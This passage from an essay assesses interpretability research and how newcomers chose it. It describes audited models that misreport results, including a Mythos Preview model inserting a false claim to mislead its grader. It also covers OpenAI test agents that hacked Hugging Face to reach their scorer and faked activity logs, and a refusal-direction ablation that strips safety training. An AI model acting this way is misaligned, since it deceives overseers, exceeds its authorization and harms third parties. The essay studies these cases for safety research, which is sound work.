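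$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

For comparison, they therefore ran the method on 50 ordinary programming conversations between Claude and Anthropic's staff. It marked two of them (4%), both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It wrote such suspicions more than 5% of the time in only one set, which checked whether the model would blackmail an engineer.

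Nobody knows what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate changed in the expected direction. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. Making the tests look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The method therefore probably detects something related to suspicion, although a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

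The blackmail test is an exception, because suspicions were found more often in the model's writing than in its activations. They took up a small part of a long response, and the 50 random points usually missed them. Someone who used only the autoencoder would have overlooked suspicions the model had stated openly.

The researchers acknowledged that a developer might learn the same thing by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They preferred the autoencoder because the model could lie, or might realize it was in a test only when asked. These are good reasons to expect an advantage, but by the standard that Marks, a co-author of the study, set for practical tasks, somebody should still measure how well asking works.

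### How developers and investigators looked for motives in 2026

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' explanations showed that the model repeatedly represented the user's first language as Russian, long before it wrote any Russian. From this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers had not, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

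In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool that its auditors had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on it. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the number. The researchers took this as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features also indicated that the model had calculated the answer in advance. DeepMind's team had hoped that interpretability would help explain single strange incidents like this one.

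The case from Mythos Preview looks more worrying. The model had to complete a programming task without macros, which are a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. Its written output gave no reason, but the explanations from the internal method described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. A careful reader could have noticed the false statement without any special tool. The internal method added evidence about the motive, but an invented explanation would also be hardest to detect when it concerns a motive.

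The most serious incident of 2026 came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a different kind of investigation, in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why the agents did this. One of the researchers was Ryan Greenblatt, who had questioned the usefulness of mechanistic interpretability in 2023.

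The analysis relied mainly on text. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also talked with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had deactivated the model used for about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't run it or experiment on its internals.

The text showed that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and were looking for a way to fool the program that they thought would score them. An automatic analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. Agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

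Agents were so open partly because they apparently weren't trying to hide their reasoning, even though at least 20% showed an interest in altering the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had successfully faked, mostly in small tests. METR suggested that agents may have left their reasoning undisguised because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it. Segerie had hoped in 2023 that dangerous models would reason in readable English, and in this incident they mostly did.

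The investigators' main difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they relied on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One didn't make clear that an attacker had behaved deceptively when it submitted malicious code with a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it sometimes lied in its analysis. OpenAI could still run GPT-5.6 Sol, so using a probe or another internal check on the AI analysts might have been more practical than studying the model that OpenAI had switched off.

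### The results by task

The table brings together the main comparisons, including Minder and colleagues' earlier test with model organisms.

| Task | Best internal method | Best black-box method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden instruction or the user's gender (Cywiński and colleagues) | Logit lens and sparse autoencoders | Prefilling and user persona sampling | Black-box methods won, with over 90% |
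| Find a secret word by asking directly (Cywiński and colleagues) | None worked well | None worked well | No clear winner |
| Find one of 14 behaviours in 56 models (*AuditBench*) | Activation oracles and one kind of steering vector | Text completion with a helper | Black-box method won, with 58.0% |
| Find a behaviour in the hardest of those models (*AuditBench*) | No real gain | No real gain | At most 2.1 points better than conversation |
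| Find the secret interest in reward models without training data (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Natural language autoencoder | Conversation | Internal method won |
| Name the broad subject of a model's narrow training (Minder and colleagues) | Difference in activations, 91% | Conversation, 39% | Internal method won, probably helped by traces of the training |
| Detect suspicion of a test in Opus 4.6 (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Natural language autoencoder, above 5% on 10 of 16 sets | Reading the response, above 5% on 1 of 16 | Internal method found more, but nobody knows the true rate |
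| Explain the attack on Hugging Face (METR) | Not part of the main evidence | Reading messages and written reasoning | Text revealed the agents' main motives |

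## Whether newcomers could have done the alternative work, and how much of it was needed

Most of the recent comparisons of auditing methods used models and tools that didn't exist in December 2022, when people started picking projects from Nanda's problem list. It would therefore be unfair to blame a student starting then for not auditing a model with a hidden objective. The better questions are which alternatives a beginner could have taken up at the time, who would have supervised them, and how many people could have usefully done each kind of work.

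### When each kind of work became possible

| Work | What a newcomer needed | When it became practical |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how models behave | A chatbot or a small public model | By 2022 |
| Governance research | Time to read and somebody to comment on drafts | By 2022 |
| Finding trojans in image classifiers | A public classifier and one graphics processor | By 2022 |
| Testing circuit-finding methods on known circuits | Tracr's compiled networks | 2023 |
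| Comparing methods on a chat model with safety training | Llama 2 or a similar public model | July 2023 |
| Building simple model organisms | The same models and a little further training | Late 2023 |
| Comparing sparse autoencoders with probes on larger models | Public autoencoders for those models | Late 2024 |
| Building models with concealed objectives | Methods for training on invented documents | 2025 |

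These dates are approximate, and a determined student could have done some of the work earlier with a weaker model. Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 made the largest difference. Before then, outsiders could inspect the internals of hardly any chat models with extensive safety training, so they had little chance to study how those internals lead such models to refuse requests.

Trojans were an earlier option, but few students could have afforded to pay human judges like those used in Casper's 2023 study. His competition removed that obstacle in September 2023 for anyone who only wanted to find the secret triggers, because an entrant's answer was either right or wrong.

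Some of the most useful models to study, such as those that behave differently when they recognise a test, appeared later still. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, before 2025 researchers had seen little more than comments in a model's output that a question looked like a test. Nobody in 2023 could therefore have built a career on suppressing this behaviour.

### Whether beginners could do anything else

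When Segerie complained in 2023 that too many junior researchers were doing interpretability, somebody replied that interpretability was almost the only thing they could work on productively. A weaker defence in the same discussion was that interpretability, even if useless in itself, supplied endless puzzles for people learning technical machine learning.

Some good evidence supports the reply. The ARENA organiser who objected to Segerie's figures recalled that the final projects Redwood Research suggested for its own machine learning course were all either on interpretability or not about safety. That course ran in 2022, a year before two Redwood researchers pressed Nanda on whether interpretability was useful. If even Redwood had no list of other safety projects suitable for beginners, a student could hardly have been expected to write one.

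Employers and mentors were also scarce. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists three organisations that specialise in testing what AI systems can do: METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. All three date from 2023, although METR began earlier as a team inside another organisation. By 2025 they had about 100 technical staff between them. Anyone who wanted to do this work in early 2022 had far fewer people to learn from.

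But "almost the only thing" is too strong, because beginners had already produced projects on testing AI systems at Apart Research's December 2022 hackathon. Segerie had also organised two hackathons on spurious correlations, the accidental patterns a model learns from its training data. He strongly encouraged participants to use interpretability, but nobody did. He admitted that this was weak evidence of how useful interpretability was, though it is better evidence that beginners could attempt a practical problem without it.

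A stronger example came in October 2023, when Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2's chat models, including the largest, for less than $200 per model. They used one graphics processor and a publicly available fine-tuning method. Lermen did the work in the MATS programme, with Ladish as his mentor. The work required no interpretability, and its result mattered to anyone deciding whether companies should publish powerful models.

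*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first of a series of annual surveys, named Ladish among the people doing this kind of work. It put attacks on current models, model organisms and trojans under one heading. It gave a question mark instead of an estimate of how many people worked on them, so a newcomer could not have used it to tell whether the area was neglected.

Lermen had a mentor with a suitable problem, which most beginners didn't. In the discussion of Segerie's post, Leo Gao argued that people can't simply move research effort from one subject to another, because they rarely do good work on problems that don't excite them or on which they never seem to make progress. He thought interpretability had an advantage here, but he wanted researchers to find problems that matter and make those easier to get excited about, rather than all work on whatever is easiest.

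Much of the criticism of newcomers is therefore more convincing as criticism of the people who taught and funded them. Students can choose only projects that someone offers them or that they can invent themselves. A list of 200 beginner problems in testing AI systems, with difficulty ratings, code and a weekend event, might have changed what newcomers worked on in 2023 more than another essay about theories of impact did.

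### The project on refusal

Andy Arditi's work on refusal is a useful test of these claims because both sides can reasonably cite it. His first experiments followed Nanda and Greenblatt's 2023 dialogue, and he continued the project in MATS that winter with Nanda as his mentor. In 2024 he and his colleagues published the results as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

The method is simple. The researchers gave a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averaged its activations for each set. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, $r$. They then removed that direction from every activation $a$ while the model was answering:

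$$r = \bar{a}_\text{harmful} - \bar{a}_\text{harmless}, \qquad a' = a - (\hat{r} \cdot a)\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to a length of 1, so the formula subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains. After this subtraction, models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones. Both interventions worked on 13 public chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

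DeepMind's team cites the result as an example of understanding that passes a practical test. If one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply, and the researchers could have found that it didn't. The result doesn't meet the standard Greenblatt had proposed for the project, which was to write innocent-looking requests that the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues produced such refusals by changing the model's activations, which is much easier than predicting which words will have the same effect.

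The method removed safety training more cheaply than existing techniques, but it didn't make anything newly possible, since Lermen and colleagues had already done the same by further training. Hobbyists soon used it to strip refusals from public models, which is a real drawback of publishing it. The method also became useful for defence. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a paper by Lei Yu and colleagues among Meta's safety work. They removed the refusal direction during training and taught models to refuse anyway, which made the models harder to jailbreak. This is a kind of latent adversarial training, one of the projects Casper had recommended in 2023.

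A defender of the newcomers can say that a newcomer's interpretability project produced a tool that others used on a safety problem within about a year. A critic can answer that Arditi was doing what critics had asked for. He studied a behaviour of real chatbots instead of a toy task, and his experienced mentor had just spent hours arguing with sceptics about which projects were worth doing. His final method also needed neither a full circuit nor a sparse autoencoder, although Nanda's original plan had included training one.

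I think both are right about this project, but neither can generalise far from it. People remember it because it succeeded, and one success is weak evidence of what the average beginner's project achieved.

### Whether the choice was a mistake

A critic who calls the newcomers' choice wrong may mean that they should have known better at the time, a criticism that is fairer to those who chose later. Hendrycks published his low ratings for transparency in 2022, but Casper's series began only in February 2023, and Segerie's list of alternatives followed that August. Somebody who picked a circuit from Nanda's list in January 2023 could have read hundreds of pages encouraging the work but only one serious warning against it.

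The criticism of how people worked is stronger, since probes and prompts were already available. In any of those years, a student who spent two months on a complicated method without trying a simple one made an avoidable mistake. But many students had learned their standards from senior researchers, and DeepMind's own team measured its progress by reconstruction error for most of 2024.

The choice may also have been reasonable at the time and become outdated since. This fits the projects on small algorithmic tasks well. In 2022 nobody knew how much of a network people could reverse engineer, and the question was worth some effort. The results were disappointing, and new models gave researchers better things to study, so starting the same project today is harder to justify.

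The most favourable judgement is that exploratory interpretability was the right choice because it trained people and produced tools that later proved useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example of a skill that carries over. Nanda told Wiblin how researchers find where a model stores a fact, such as which sport Michael Jordan plays, by swapping activations between two prompts. The researcher has to change one thing, keep everything else the same and consider what else could explain the result. DeepMind's team considers this similar to choosing precise edits to a prompt, which it did when investigating why Gemini resisted being shut down.

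The similarity is real, but other kinds of research also teach controlled experiments. The team also suspects that people who like empirical science were more likely to choose interpretability, in which case the field attracted the skill as well as teaching it. Training could also waste time. One reader of Segerie's post had met smart people who were stuck in aimless exploration, and warned that people don't feel the harm of slowly wasting time until the project fails.

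Nobody has compared newcomers who chose interpretability with similar people who chose something else, so the size of the training benefit is unknown. There is better evidence that many choices were reasonable at the time but poorly tested, and that the same choices are harder to defend now.

### An illustration of dividing 100 people

Even if every newcomer chose sensibly, too many of them might have chosen the same thing. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people divide themselves among interpretability and two alternatives, and that an area with $n$ people produces a value of

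$$v(n) = a \ln\left(1 + \frac{n}{5}\right)$$

The number $a$ measures how valuable the area is, and the logarithm makes each extra person add less than the one before. Let $a$ be 10 for interpretability and 6 for each alternative, so that interpretability is clearly the best area.

| People in interpretability | People in each alternative | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 6 | 38.7 |
| 80 | 10 | 41.5 |
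| About 47 | About 26 | 45.5 |
| About 33 | About 33 | 44.8 |

The top row resembles the division of final projects on the 2023 ARENA course. The best division puts fewer than half the people in interpretability and raises the total by about 18%. An equal division does almost as well, so people can improve on a lopsided division without knowing the ideal numbers.

One more person adds about $a/(n + 5)$. The next person to join interpretability, which has 88 people, adds 10/93, or 0.11, while the next to join an alternative with six people adds 6/11, or 0.55, about five times as much. The 88/6/6 division would be best only if interpretability's $a$ were about 8.5 times that of each alternative (93 divided by 11).

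The result depends mostly on how quickly returns diminish, and nobody has measured that for safety research. The formula assumes that the areas don't affect each other, but a good benchmark can make every interpretability researcher more productive, which would favour moving people into benchmarks. It also treats people as interchangeable. Even if newcomers were only half as productive in the alternatives, perhaps for lack of teaching material, the next newcomer would still add about 0.38 there, more than three times as much as in interpretability.

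A shortage of mentors matters more. If each alternative could take only ten people, the best division would be 80/10/10, which achieves about two-fifths of the possible gain. Getting the rest would require more places, and an experienced researcher who became a mentor might do more good than several students who changed subject.

On Ngo's argument from discovery, a few breakthroughs may account for most of a field's value, which can completely change the best division of people. Suppose each person in interpretability also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breakthrough worth 438 units, nearly ten times the total value of the best division above. That adds 0.438 to each person's expected contribution, however many others work in the field, and is just enough to make 88/6/6 the best division. But if people in the alternatives have the same chance, the extra terms cancel out and the best division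 is again about 47/26/26. Anyone who defends a crowded field with this argument therefore has to believe that breakthroughs are much more likely there than elsewhere, and that the 88th person would find something the other 87 would miss.

### Where researchers worked in 2025 and 2026

The best count of people comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates that 604 full-time staff were doing technical safety work in 2025. Adding up its list of organisations by category gives these totals:

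| Main area of the organisation | Full-time technical staff |
|---|---|
| Mixed technical research | 190 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | 4 |
| Everything else | 37 |

Interpretability's share is about 20%, far below its share of the ARENA projects. The first figure covers employed staff, while the second covers students on a course that taught interpretability. Still, the working field was much less concentrated on interpretability than the 2023 figures might suggest.

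The author put each organisation in a single category, which distorts the totals. All 40 people counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, although the company also has teams for control and for testing alignment. All 30 at Google DeepMind are listed under mixed research, although they include Nanda's team. The author based the numbers on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and called the estimates intuitive guesses. Some readers thought the figures for the large companies were too low. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown to a couple of hundred people, which also suggests that 122 is too low.

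The share depends even more on what counts as safety work. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the routine training that makes a company's models behave better. If none of them are already among the 604, including them would lower interpretability's share to about 11%. Arb spent only about two hours on each entry, so this figure is also rough.

Interpretability makes up a larger share of published papers. Among papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, a language model classified 2,328 as AI safety, and 657 of those (28%) as mainly about interpretability. It classified 55 as being about tests of dangerous capabilities, nine about control and five about model organisms. These small numbers overstate how neglected the topics were, because much safety research never goes to these conferences and a paper that tests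 an interpretability method on a model organism could be counted under only one topic. Even so, the figures give little support to the claim that work on model organisms was overcrowded.

Work outside technical research grew fastest. The same author estimated that non-technical staff grew from 100 in 2022 to about 500 in 2025, while technical staff grew from 300 to about 600. The later count includes more organisations, so part of the growth may come from better counting. But new government bodies, such as the European AI Office with about 50 staff, created jobs that a newcomer in 2022 couldn't have applied for.

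These counts don't show what newcomers are choosing now, and they don't separate exploratory from practical work within interpretability. Arb's survey, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025), has a separate entry for practical work, *Pragmatic interpretability*, so some of the people critics would once have asked to change direction may already have done so.

### What newcomers hear now

Interpretability is still easy to enter. In September 2025 Nanda told beginners that it was unusually easy to learn alone, because it had plenty of teaching material and needed little computing power. He had already advised people without a strong preference to consider more neglected areas. The two pieces of advice are compatible, but a beginner looking for the easiest field to learn will notice the one about interpretability sooner.

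For those who do choose interpretability, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends subjects that few people have examined. In late 2025 it said that making a large contribution to understanding reasoning models was much easier than making one to improving sparse autoencoders. It also warned against chasing a newly famous discovery, because many others will have the same idea. Newcomers don't need to invent a method. Standard methods often work on problems where nobody has properly tried them, and finding out which ones work is a useful result.

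The team also considers curiosity-driven projects harder than focused ones, because they require better judgement about which leads to follow. It suggests that people whose explorations keep producing nothing should switch to a focused project, where they can build the skills to explore more successfully later. By contrast, beginners in 2022 and 2023 usually explored first and expected to find a practical use afterwards.

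The team advises people to check, before starting, whether their project benefits from studying a model's internals or explaining its behaviour. If it doesn't, the team says, "perhaps you should do something else!"
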